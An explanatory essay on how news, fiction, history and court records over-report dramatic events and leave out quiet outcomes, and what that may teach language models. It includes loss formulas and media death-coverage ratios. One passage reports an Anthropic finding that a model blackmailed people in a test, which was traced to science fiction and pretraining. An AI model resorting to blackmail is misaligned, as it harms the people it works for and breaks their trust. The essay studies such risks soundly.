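# Why human writing over-reports dramatic events, and what that teaches language models

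## The argument and the background it needs

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and they underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including news, history, fiction, court records, manuals and forum threads. This writing describes some events far more often than people experience them. Most people will never take part in a coup, discover that a business partner has been robbing them for years, or have to decide whether a radar signal is a nuclear attack. A model is trained on thousands of accounts of such events before anyone asks it a question.

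A *pivotal situation* is a rare situation in which one decision has large and hard-to-reverse consequences. Companies now let language models send email, run software and manage accounts, so a model can face a pivotal situation as well as write about one. Its training text may have prepared it for this, but it may also have learned the version in which things go wrong, since writers have less reason to describe a *quiet outcome*, in which a crisis is averted, someone declines a temptation or a conflict calms down.

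### From text predictor to assistant

To train a language model, software first splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Repeating this over a huge corpus is called *pretraining*. It is the first and largest stage of training, and it produces a *base model*. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, written for lay readers, compares a base model to an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete.

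A model needs more than grammar to autocomplete text well. The longer post of the same name, *The persona selection model* (2026), gives the example of a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model wrote that David gives her a lukewarm reference, which requires keeping track of what each of them wants and knows. A *persona* is a character of this sort that a model acts as.

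Developers then put the base model through *post-training*, the later stages that turn the text predictor into an assistant with a set character. They train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the replies they like. *The persona selection model* argues that pretraining teaches a model many possible characters, and that post-training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, more likely. If that is right, what the assistant does in an emergency depends partly on the characters in its pretraining text.

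A reader of *The persona selection model*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that most of its evidence would have seemed just as supportive if the experiments had come out the other way. The reader said that surprising predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence, but conceded that one result was harder to explain away. In that experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. The post leaves open how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains.

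### Measuring over-reporting

The *lived frequency* of a kind of event is how often it happens in the world, measured per person, per hour or as a share of all events of its class. Its *text share* is the share of a body of writing that describes it. The *representation ratio* is the text share divided by the lived frequency, with the latter expressed as a share. Writing over-reports the event when this ratio is above 1 and under-reports it when the ratio is below 1.

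Suppose business partners in some town have 10,000 disputes in a year. In 10 of them, one partner has been stealing from the other, and the remaining 9,990 end in a talk, a new contract or a polite parting. That year, people there write 200 equally long articles and stories about partners' disputes, and 60 of them are about the thefts. Theft then has a share in life of 0.1% and a text share of 30%, so its representation ratio is 300. The ratio for all the other disputes together is about 0.7.

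Both shares have to refer to the same class of events, here disputes between partners. Comparing the 60 articles with everything the town wrote, including recipes and football results, would require a count of everything that happened there, which nobody has. The absolute number of accounts matters too. If the town had written about events in proportion to how often they happened, 200 texts would have contained an average of 0.2 stories about theft, and someone who read them all would probably never have come across the case.

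### What the training loss counts

Pretraining minimises one number, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token, given the tokens before it. A token adds almost nothing to the sum if its probability was close to 1, and adds more the lower its probability was. Every token has the same weight, 1/T.

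Now sort the tokens by the situation that their passage describes. If sₖ is the share of tokens in passages about situation k, and Lₖ is the average loss on those tokens, then the same loss is

L = Σ sₖ · Lₖ

Only the grouping has changed. The weight sₖ is the text share of situation k, measured in tokens, and each training step pulls the model towards better predictions about that situation in proportion to this weight. The formula doesn't include importance, so a page about a decision to launch missiles weighs as much as an equally long page about descaling a kettle. It doesn't include lived frequency either, which affects training only through how much people write. In the invented town, theft makes up 0.1% of the disputes but 30% of the weight.

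This weighting also affects what a model learns at all. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use a loss of the same form, which adds up task losses weighted by each task's frequency in the data. They prove that a simplified linear model with room for N features minimizes this loss by keeping the N features with the highest product of task frequency and error removed. They then mixed two artificial tasks, a comparison and a modular addition, into ordinary pretraining text at frequencies from about 8 in a thousand down to about 2 in a hundred million, and trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rare. In a small model, updates from common text overwrite what the model learned from a rare example before the next one appears, while a larger model keeps enough of it to build on. Models also learn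 common patterns early in training and rarer knowledge later, according to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025).

So a high representation ratio does not guarantee learning. Writing can over-report an event 300-fold, and the event can still make up too little of all text for a small model to learn it. The minimum share is unclear for something like a coup. Huang and colleagues used three-token puzzles that resembled nothing else in the data. An account of a coup is probably easier to learn, because it shares most of its vocabulary and much of its plot with other political writing.

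The loss also determines which probabilities a model should learn, because its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows why. When a token doesn't appear, training pushes its score down by p, its predicted probability, and when it does appear, training pushes the score up by 1 − p. On average, the pushes cancel when p equals the token's frequency. A model that had read only the town's 200 texts, and had to continue a story about two partners who have fallen out, would therefore give theft a probability of about 30%. That is correct as a forecast of the next page, but 300 times too high as a forecast of what happens between business partners.

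Kar's main result is an exception to this rule. Adam, a common training algorithm, divides each push by a running measure of recent pushes. That measure is largest just after a rare token has appeared, so the upward push shrinks most. In a simplified model with batches of 4,096 tokens and one typical setting, a token that makes up 12 in a million of the text settles at about 77% of its true frequency, and one that makes up 1.2 in a million at about 3%. The effect matters less here because the shortfall fades as batches grow, and the runs by Huang and colleagues used roughly four million tokens per step. At that size, Kar's formula gives almost no shortfall for either token. The result also concerns single tokens, and people describe coups mostly in common words.

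Developers conventionally weight every token equally in training, but they could do otherwise. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) surveys alternatives, such as giving more weight to tokens about which the model is uncertain, or training only on tokens that a second model scores as useful. It proposes giving more weight to words that are distinctive of their document. None of these schemes weights a passage by how consequential the decision in it is.

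### The hopeful argument and its rivals

With this background, the case for optimism runs as follows.

1. Writing over-reports pivotal situations.
2. The over-reporting survives the selection and filtering that turn writing into training data.
3. Models learn from those accounts.
4. What they learn carries over from continuing a text to acting in a situation.
5. What carries over is good conduct.

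If all five hold, a model's first real crisis is in an important sense familiar to it, and its developers have less reason to worry that such crises rarely come up in testing.

Parts of this argument have already been published. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, report that people who build models commonly believe the language of fiction is rich enough to cover all manner of social phenomena, and that this belief has gone mostly unexamined. Their account covers at most the first three steps of the argument. *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends wider training data as one safety measure among several. It also argues that dividing situations into those inside and outside the training data is too crude, because new situations vary in how close they are to what a model has seen. Pope (2023), in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*,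 removes one reason for pessimism by arguing that human evolution offers little evidence about how one trained system handles new inputs. People sometimes point out that evolution shaped humans in one environment and that humans now behave differently in another. Pope answers that each generation learns afresh from its own surroundings, so the comparison is between two learners with different training data.

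The worrying argument shares the first four steps, but in its fifth, the dramatic version carries over, with its betrayals and bad endings. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) comes close to this, proposing that the narrative conventions of human writing become built-in tendencies that influence the direction of a model's output. It also describes prosocial stories as statistically dominant in human text, which supports the optimists. Anthropic has made a narrower claim about its own models. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company's researchers as writing that a model that resorted to blackmail in a test had most likely learned such behavior from science fiction.

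Because the two arguments share four steps, evidence that reading shapes action strengthens both. If reading does not shape action, both arguments fail, and pivotal situations are simply unfamiliar. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the resulting difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers cannot safely give a powerful system a real chance to do catastrophic harm just to see whether it declines. Plaut, a researcher at Berkeley, argues in a research agenda that systems in general use will inevitably meet conditions unlike their training, which would mean that no amount of reading can prepare them for every situation. Plaut suggests that in such conditions they should act cautiously, for instance by asking for help.

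### How each step can fail

Writing that over-reports dramatic events may still miss the cases that matter. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes the general tendency, known as reporting bias, for people to leave ordinary events unstated and discuss unusual ones at length. But people can only report events they know about, so a betrayal that nobody discovered goes unreported. Dilemmas that only an AI system could face have no historical record, though there may be plenty of fiction about them.

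Developers choose which text to train on, and their choices can reduce the number of dramatic accounts a model sees. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) found narrative spread unequally across the categories of data in Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens. A developer who cuts back on books or forum posts for unrelated reasons may therefore remove many accounts of crises. A model may also be too small to learn from the accounts that remain, as the runs by Huang and colleagues show.

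What a model learns from reading can carry over only partly to how it acts. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained further on 6,000 stories about human characters took on the characters' traits, more so when the characters resembled the assistant. A colonel weighing a coup resembles a chatbot less than a helpful clerk does, so the most dramatic accounts may transfer least. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case at hand, and it found that documents about AI systems in high-stakes scenes do shift what a model chooses. Transfer from small stakes to large ones is also incomplete. In *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize to …*, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, took the safe option in about 2% of gambles with astronomical stakes. After training on low-stakes gambles, it did so in about 70%, but it still took the risk in nearly a third.

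Finally, a model's conduct can be bad even when everything carries over. A model that predicts text produces the likely continuation, and Steinhardt's *Aligning Massive Models* points out that the most likely response is not necessarily the best one. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* traces the blackmail in the company's tests mainly to the pretrained model, whose tendencies post-training had failed to correct.

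### Reading, estimating and acting

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three things: having read about a situation, correctly estimating how often it occurs, and acting well in it.

Frequent descriptions of a situation can make it harder to judge how often it occurs. *Event knowledge in large language models* suggests that because unlikely events get so much coverage, models may predict them as readily as likely ones. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects, where writers tend to mention the exceptions, and concluded that very large models can overcome some of this bias. Colours are a simple case, because some texts state the usual colour of a banana outright, whereas few state how rarely business partners rob each other.

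People can act well in situations they have never faced. Carlsmith gives the example of his best friend Bob, who has never had the chance to kill him. Carlsmith is confident from Bob's character that Bob would not do it if he could. Knowing a lot about a situation also does not make someone act well in it, since a practised swindler knows more about fraud than most honest people do.

A wrong sense of how often things happen can still lead an otherwise well-behaved assistant to act badly. Suppose an assistant handles correspondence for businesses in the invented town and takes the 30% from its reading as the real rate of theft. If it reports theft in 30% of disputes, it will make 300 reports for every 1,000 disputes, and on average at most one of those reports will concern a real thief.

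## How dramatic events get written down and quiet outcomes do not

The writers in the invented town exaggerated theft without meaning to. They picked subjects that seemed worth a page, and a quarrel that ended in a new contract rarely did. Real texts over-report dramatic events in much the same way, through choices that seem sensible to the people making them. News, fiction, history and law each choose subjects by a different rule, so each distorts the world differently.

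### Leaving out what the listener knows

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation follow rules they rarely think about. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers give as much information as is needed and no more. Someone who gets home late says that the train broke down, but they don't mention a train that ran normally, because the listener already assumes it did.

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the maxim to explain why programs that learn about the world by counting statements in text get it wrong. Writers mention murder more often than breathing, for instance. Alongside Grice's rule they put a second pressure, the wish to be interesting, which they regard as psychological or social rather than linguistic. They then offer five hypotheses:

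1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. They mention a man with one leg, but not a man with two. Nobody adds that a suicide bomber died, though they may add that a crashed car was a write-off, since not every crash ends that way.
2. The more people value something, the more they say about it, even if it is unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire in California cover the houses it destroyed and the people it killed, but not the chipmunks.
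3. Unusual facts still go unmentioned if they are trivial. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but it hardly ever comes up.
4. The bias varies by genre. Sports pages over-report matches, and a business paper over-reports something else.
5. Some of the knowledge that people need to understand a text almost never appears in one, because they are born with it or acquire it before they can talk. An example is that you can't grab something that is out of reach.

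The paper illustrates these hypotheses rather than testing each one, but they fit pivotal situations well. A coup is unexpected and important to many people, so the first two hypotheses suggest that people are likely to write about it, and the third explains why rarity alone would not be enough. The fifth is a problem for the hopeful argument, because some of what keeps a conflict from escalating may be unspoken knowledge of this kind, such as when to drop a subject or how long to wait before phoning back.

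Ordinary facts do leave indirect traces in writing. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. The second example also shows that people report that nothing happened when the listener would have expected damage. But even in such indirect phrases, Gordon and Van Durme found many more references to a plane that crashed than to a plane that landed.

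### News

The best-known account of how events become news is *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965). It compares the world to a huge set of radio stations that never stop broadcasting, and lists twelve factors that affect which signals a person turning the dial would notice. An event is more likely to become news if it is large, clear in meaning, relevant or culturally close to the reader, and surprising but still comprehensible. It also helps if the event fits what people expect or want to hear, and if it involves powerful countries, powerful people or named individuals. Editors also tend to stay with a running story and look for a varied mix of stories.

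The remaining two factors, timing and harm, reinforce each other. A daily paper favours events that begin and end between two issues, such as a murder, whereas a dam takes years to build and makes the paper when someone inaugurates it. Harm usually happens faster than benefit. Bringing up a person takes some twenty years, while an accident can kill one in a moment. People also agree more easily about harmful events, and such events are less predictable wherever people regard progress as normal. Galtung and Ruge thought unpredictability could also reverse the bias. They noted that when an important person is seriously ill, papers give more attention to the slightest improvement than to the steady decline.

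They also proposed that the factors add up, so some combinations should be especially newsworthy. Bad news about powerful people means a struggle for power at the top of society, and bad news about individuals means a scandal. Coups and betrayals therefore score highly almost by definition. An event that is weak on one factor, such as one in a distant country, needs to be strong on another. In TRANSCEND's *Foreign Correspondence 50 Years Later* (2020), Galtung wrote that poor countries make the news through earthquakes, major wars and military coups with much killing, while rich ones can do it with the birth of a prince.

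Galtung and Ruge expected everyone from the reporter to the reader to select events by the same rules and to play up whatever made them newsworthy. Four foreign press agencies supplied about 87% of what four Norwegian newspapers printed about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, so the editors in Oslo were choosing from material that others had already filtered. But Galtung and Ruge based their list of what makes events newsworthy on general reasoning, and they acknowledged that they had no independent record of what had happened to compare the news with.

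In a later study, *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) coded 711 lead stories from prominent pages of ten British newspapers in November 2014. They classed 442 (62%) as bad news, 345 as surprising and 137 (19%) as good news, and a story could belong to several classes. Their revised list of fifteen news values separates conflict from other bad news and adds drama, meaning unfolding stories such as sieges, searches and court cases. They acknowledge that counting published stories can't fully separate the choice of an event from the way a journalist wrote it up.

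Readers are partly responsible too, because they click more often on negative headlines. Upworthy, a website famous for its viral headlines, used to show random groups of visitors different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed thousands of these experiments. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These effects are small. One negative word would raise an average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive of experiments, later reported that a technical fault had probably spoiled the randomisation in up to 22% of them, but the findings were nearly identical without those. Because the competing headlines all belonged to one story, the experiments show that readers prefer negative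 wording, but not that they prefer stories about negative events.

Evidence on whole articles is mixed. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) studied 95,282 articles from four American and British outlets and estimated that negative ones received 91% more shares. But *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) found that negative posts drew about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than others, based on 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Only about 12.6% of the posts were negative.

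The studies measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict between their results. Harcup and O'Neill looked at lead stories, where competition for space is strongest, while Talaga and colleagues included every post about the weather, sport and celebrities. People may also read about a plane crash, or send the article to a friend, without wanting to press "like". Still, the Facebook data fit poorly with the popular idea that news is mostly bad because audiences always reward bad news.

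The claim that writers prefer unusual events holds up better against these objections than the claim that they prefer bad ones. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) points out that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. A rare death gives reporters a new story and a victim they can name and picture.

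Someone who knew the world only from front pages would expect change to be sudden, usually for the worse, and caused by an identifiable person. They would know that a government fell on Tuesday but very little about how it had survived the previous nine years.

### Fiction

Novelists can invent events, so they don't have to match how often things happen in real life. But they need a plot, and a plot needs conflict, in which someone or something stands in the way of what a character wants. Audiences like the conflict to be serious. Our World in Data notes that the taste behind crime coverage also supports television crime dramas, disaster films and podcasts about real murders.

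People feel this pressure even when they tell true stories aloud. The American linguist William Labov, who recorded people's accounts of their own lives, observed that a storyteller has to fend off the question "So what?". Narrators therefore fill their stories with what he called evaluation, remarks that show the events were frightening, strange or funny enough to be worth telling. An ordinary day gives them little to evaluate. To get people talking, Labov sometimes asked whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed.

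Fiction can show pivotal situations that news reporters rarely witness, such as the night before a betrayal. Shakespeare's Macbeth spends much of the first act wondering whether to murder his king, and at one point tells his wife that they will go no further, but she persuades him to go ahead. If he had kept to his decision, the play would have ended there. Writers can let a character refuse for good, but then they usually need another source of danger.

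Fiction also distorts the meaning of small clues. A page missing from a real account book is probably in the wrong folder, but in a novel it is probably evidence of a crime, since the author had no other reason to mention it. Someone who learned about people only from novels would understand temptation, motive and remorse unusually well, but would be far too quick to suspect wrongdoing.

### History

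Before historians can choose what to write about, someone has to write a document and keep it. Governments, courts, armies and churches did much of this writing and keeping. Gordon and Van Durme retell a story about Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense. According to its founder, Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it knew of from earlier times was famous.

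The selection that affects news probably affects archives too. Galtung and Ruge assumed that diplomats choose material for their dispatches much as journalists do, partly because diplomats read newspapers. Historians of foreign policy then rely on those dispatches. A war leaves orders, casualty lists, memoirs and treaties, whereas a border dispute that two governments quietly drop may leave only a few letters. Some researchers suspect a similar bias towards escalation in writing on international relations.

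Histories do cover slow changes that the news misses, such as falling child mortality, because a historian can take a century as the unit. Galtung and Ruge made a similar point when they wrote that weeklies and yearbooks partly make up for what daily papers miss. Archives also contain plenty of ordinary life, in parish registers, tax rolls and account books. But these are mostly lists, which might record that a man paid his rent in 1340 but not what he thought when his brother suggested withholding it.

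Someone who read only histories would have a poor idea of how many people have ever held power. They would know in detail how certain wars began but have little to compare them with, because histories contain little about the disputes that looked similar but did not lead to war.

### Law

Court records are also selective because the parties can keep a dispute out of court, even though a judge can't reject a case for being dull. About two-thirds of US cases settle, according to Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, and judges dispose of many others before trial.

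Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, proposed a model of which disputes go the whole way. Each side estimates the chance that the plaintiff, the person suing, would win. A trial is expensive for both, so they do better to agree on a payment unless their estimates are far apart. The model has them go to trial only if

Pₚ − P_d > (C − S) / J

Here Pₚ is the plaintiff's estimate of their own chance of winning, P_d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the sum at stake.

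Suppose someone in the invented town sues a business partner for $100,000 in missing money. A trial would cost each side $15,000, and a settlement $2,500. The right-hand side is then (30,000 − 5,000) / 100,000, or 0.25, so they go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 25 percentage points higher than the defendant's. The estimates below adapt an example by Klerman and Lee.

| Evidence of theft | Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Least the plaintiff accepts | Most the defendant pays | Result |
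|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 50% | 16% | $37,500 | $28,500 | Trial |
| Overwhelming | 99.9% | 97.8% | $87,400 | $110,300 | Settlement |
| Almost none | 2.2% | 0.1% | Any payment | $12,600 | Settlement |

The two sides disagree about the facts by the same amount in every row. That disagreement changes the odds a great deal when the evidence is close to the legal threshold, but very little when it is far away. So a partner who obviously stole money pays it back, and no judge writes about the case.

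Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of the cases that reach trial, whatever the legal standard, if both sides have equal amounts at stake and predict trial outcomes accurately. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies of actual win rates find a different rate, although those studies rarely meet the model's conditions. The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better.

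The direction of the selection varies, though. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed medical malpractice files, including settled claims. Of the claims that involved a real medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. Doctors who know they are at fault have good reason to settle. In thirteenth-century England, the pattern was reversed. For a time, judges there asked juries for a verdict even when a criminal accusation had been settled privately. The juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled, and 37% in those that had. A third study, of injury and similar claims in New York City, found little or no selection.

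Judgments would therefore portray betrayal very differently than novels or front pages do. If Priest and Klein's model is roughly right, someone who read only judgments would think that betrayal is usually hard to prove and that both sides tend to have a respectable argument. They would seldom read about embezzlers who confess and repay the money. This weakens the first step of the hopeful argument a little, because some of the clearest cases never get written down as judgments.

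### How the crisis ended

People also record pivotal situations selectively, writing more about those that end dramatically. An official who takes a bribe may end up in an indictment, newspaper articles and a book about corruption, while a refusal usually leaves no record. Officers who discuss a coup and decide against it have a strong reason to write nothing down, since the discussion alone could put them in prison.

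The effect is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of bad endings for each quiet outcome:

odds in text = odds in life × (text per bad ending / text per quiet outcome)

Suppose that officials receive 1,000 offers of bribes in a year, accept 100 and refuse 900. Most of the accepted bribes stay secret, but a few become scandals with enough coverage to bring the average to two articles per accepted bribe. One refusal in a hundred leads to a single article. That makes 200 articles about accepted bribes and 9 about refusals, so about 96% of the articles describe an accepted bribe, even though officials accepted only 10% of the offers.

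These numbers are invented, and the result depends entirely on the ratio in brackets, here 200. If officials successfully hid almost all the bribes they accepted, the ratio could fall to 1 or below. The bias towards bad endings should therefore be strongest where failure is public, as in a crash, a massacre or a collapsed bank, and weaker where the wrongdoer benefits from secrecy. For bribes and coups, the argument relies on people's incentives, because nobody can count the coups that officers considered and dropped.

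Commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. John Downer, in a review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*, calculates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Nobody can write about the individual crashes that better engineering and procedures have prevented, because nobody can tell which flights would have crashed. When an airliner does crash in the United States, investigators write an official history of its causes, a duty that Galison traces to a 1938 law.

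Some quiet outcomes have no witness. The same review, on an LSE blog, gives the example of a flight controller who almost confuses two aircraft's call signs and narrowly avoids a catastrophe without noticing, and so could not report it if asked.

Other averted disasters become famous. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended without a war, yet it is the subject of many books. Millions of people had followed it for days and feared the worst, so its peaceful ending was news. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Hardly anyone knew of the danger, and the wider world did not hear about it until the 1990s. The difference seems to depend on how far the crisis had gone, and how many people were watching, before someone stopped it. Readers therefore learn less about how people settle a crisis when they do it early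 and discreetly.

### Cases that cut the other way

Rescues are the most obvious exception, since journalists love them. Writers also tend to favour success, and mention people winning a race far more often than losing one. But a rescue can only happen once a disaster has begun. Harcup and O'Neill originally listed rescues as an example of good news, but their revised list has them under drama, with escapes and battles. A report on miners pulled out of a flooded shaft will probably not mention a neighbouring mine where someone replaced the pumps in spring. Rescue stories show that crises can end well, but they also suggest that this happens at the last moment and takes a hero, which is a doubtful model for anyone who could have acted a month earlier.

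Moral tales are a more serious challenge to the worry that the written record advertises treachery. Traitors come to a bad end in much of fiction and a good deal of news, so the record does not simply promote betrayal. Macbeth, for example, murders his king to take the throne and is later killed. But every story of punished betrayal includes a betrayal, so readers meet far more betrayers than they would in life. They also see nearly all of them exposed, because newspapers can't report betrayals that nobody discovered. Someone who believed both lessons would distrust their partners and expect any wrongdoing of their own to be discovered. That expectation may deter them, but only until they are in a situation where nobody could find out.

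Some famous stories are also about people who refuse. In Genesis, Joseph refuses to sleep with his master's wife, who then accuses him of assault, and he goes to prison. People tell the story partly because of the trouble his refusal causes. Refusals without consequences are more typical but make much worse stories.

Near-miss reports come closest to correcting the over-reporting of dramatic events. Woodier defines a near miss as an incident that would have happened if something had not interrupted the sequence of events. American pilots can report one confidentially to NASA. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, traces the system back to a crash near Dulles airport, outside Washington, that killed all 92 people on board. The pilot had misunderstood an ambiguous reply from the controllers. Another airline had already sent its own pilots a written warning about a similar near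 miss, but had not shared it with anyone else.

Aviation's near-miss reports exist because somebody built a system to collect them and made it safe to contribute. Few fields have done the same. Woodier writes that health care has yet to make full use of near misses, and officers who nearly joined a coup are unlikely to have a confidential way to report it. Even in aviation, the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of events. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a *New York Times* investigation that found near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or pilots had reported more.

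A written account of a near miss can also teach the wrong lesson. According to a Georgetown University article on airline safety, people can take a near miss as evidence that the system works or that it is vulnerable. The article describes an accident that followed a steep, fast approach to a fairly short runway. Pilots had used that approach successfully before, and each success could have looked like a reason to use it again. So adding quiet outcomes to the record would not automatically make readers more careful. An account of a near miss has to explain what prevented an accident, and whether it was skill or luck.

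Some safety specialists want to look beyond near misses. Erik Hollnagel objects to defining safety by how few accidents, incidents and near misses occur, according to Darby's review of his book (*Right Flight*, 2014). The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) argues that organisations can learn from everyday work without waiting for something to go wrong, because ordinary work happens all the time and slow changes show up in it early. Learning this way would mean recording the ordinary events that people leave out when they follow Grice's maxim.

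The opposite approach is to learn more from the few dramatic events that do occur. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organisations turn infrequent events into interpretations of history. They found that the methods organisations use can yield insights but don't reliably produce agreement, valid knowledge or better performance. This counts against both the hopeful argument and the worrying one. A reader of a single account of a failed coup could conclude that coups fail, that the plotters should have moved faster, or that the colonel who refused to join them saved the country. We can't tell which lesson a reader will draw just from knowing that such accounts are plentiful and that most end badly.

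## How large the distortion is

Measuring over-reporting requires comparing how often a kind of event happens with how often people write about it. No one keeps count of betrayals, so most of the measurements cover events that governments already count, such as deaths, crashes and lawsuits. They give a sense of scale, but none of them measures pivotal situations directly.

### Causes of death in the news

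The most detailed recent count comes from Our World in Data, which compared how many Americans died from each of 15 causes in 2023 with how often the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website mentioned those causes. The 15 were the twelve leading causes of death plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism, and they accounted for 76% of American deaths that year. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from these 15 causes but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide caused just under 1% and terrorism caused 16 deaths, but together they received more than half of the coverage.

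In the *New York Times*, homicide has a representation ratio of 43, terrorism more than 18,000, and heart disease about 0.1. Although the outlets differ politically, each one's coverage was much closer to the others' than to the death statistics.

The reliability of these ratios depends on what counts as a mention. Our World in Data searched a database of online news for articles that contained at least one keyword for a cause and also had related words within 1,000 words of each other. The second condition was meant to exclude passing mentions, such as the name of an illness in an obituary. The keywords for homicide include "assault", "shooting" and "killing", so an article about a violent robbery could count as homicide coverage even if everyone survived. The keywords for terrorism include "hostage" and "extremism", and the search covered foreign conflicts. An article about the hostages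 Hamas took from Israel in October 2023 could therefore count as terrorism coverage, but the 16 deaths are only those in the United States. Each cause also had its own search, so one article could count towards several causes.

The published search for heart disease contains a typing error ("hease heart"), which may have caused it to miss some articles. The error probably made little difference, because heart disease still received only 2.8% of the mentions in the *New York Times* when a single keyword was enough for a match.

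Rounding has a larger effect. Sixteen deaths are about 0.0007% of the deaths on the list, but Our World in Data's *Media Deaths Analysis*, the code for the study, rounds this to 0.001%. Without the rounding, the *New York Times* ratio for terrorism would be about 26,000. The table below uses the unrounded share and the mention counts that Our World in Data published with its charts.

| What was searched | Homicide, share of mentions | Homicide, ratio | Terrorism, share of mentions | Terrorism, ratio |
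|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 41.9% | 43 | 18.2% | 26,000 |
| *New York Times*, one keyword enough | 34.7% | 36 | 13.3% | 19,000 |
| *Washington Post* | 45.9% | 47 | 12.3% | 18,000 |
| Fox News | 52.4% | 54 | 11.0% | 16,000 |
| More than 200 US outlets | 44.1% | 45 | 8.9% | 13,000 |

The homicide ratio is between 36 and 54 under each counting method. This is fairly close to the result of an earlier analysis by Owen Shen, a student in San Diego, who used articles from the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Shen found that the news over-represented homicide by a factor of about 31 and under-represented heart disease by a factor of about 10 (Nieman Lab, 2019). His figure for terrorism was 3,900, several times lower than any in the table.

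The ratio for terrorism varies so much because the number of deaths is so small. One more attack that killed 144 people in 2023 would have divided the ratio by ten, unless newspapers had written more in response. Isch's study covers 823,406 articles from major American outlets between 1999 and 2020. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, but 36 articles for every death from terrorism. A terrorism death therefore received about 11,600 times as many articles as a death from heart disease. For the 200 outlets in 2023, the figure is about 108,000 times. Isch's period includes 2001, when terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in one day, and that may explain much of the difference. Estimates for terrorism shouldn't be much more precise than "tens of thousands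 of times", and even that may be too high for some years.

The rarest events have the highest ratios partly because a cause's share of deaths limits how high its ratio can go. A newspaper that wrote about nothing except homicide would give it a ratio of only 103, because homicide makes up almost 1% of the deaths on the list. The corresponding limit for terrorism is about 144,000. Terrorism's ratio of 26,000 is about 600 times homicide's, but the *New York Times* published more than twice as many articles that mentioned homicide, 6,469 against 2,813. Since training loss weights each topic by its share of the text, homicide would influence a language model more than terrorism if these articles were equally long, despite being far less over-reported.

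### Words on the web

Gordon and Van Durme looked beyond news, using Google's counts of words and short phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times, "hugged" 610,040 times and "exhaled" 168,985 times. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time".

We don't know how many hugs there were in the world, so these counts can't give exact ratios. The words "inhaled" and "exhaled" provide a rough check on the method. People do both equally often, yet "inhaled" occurred almost six times as often as "exhaled", perhaps because people write about inhaling smoke and fumes. A sixfold difference can therefore come from the way people use a verb, without any preference for drama. This makes small ratios between word counts weak evidence, but the comparison between murders and hugs still holds because people hug far more than six times as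 often as they murder.

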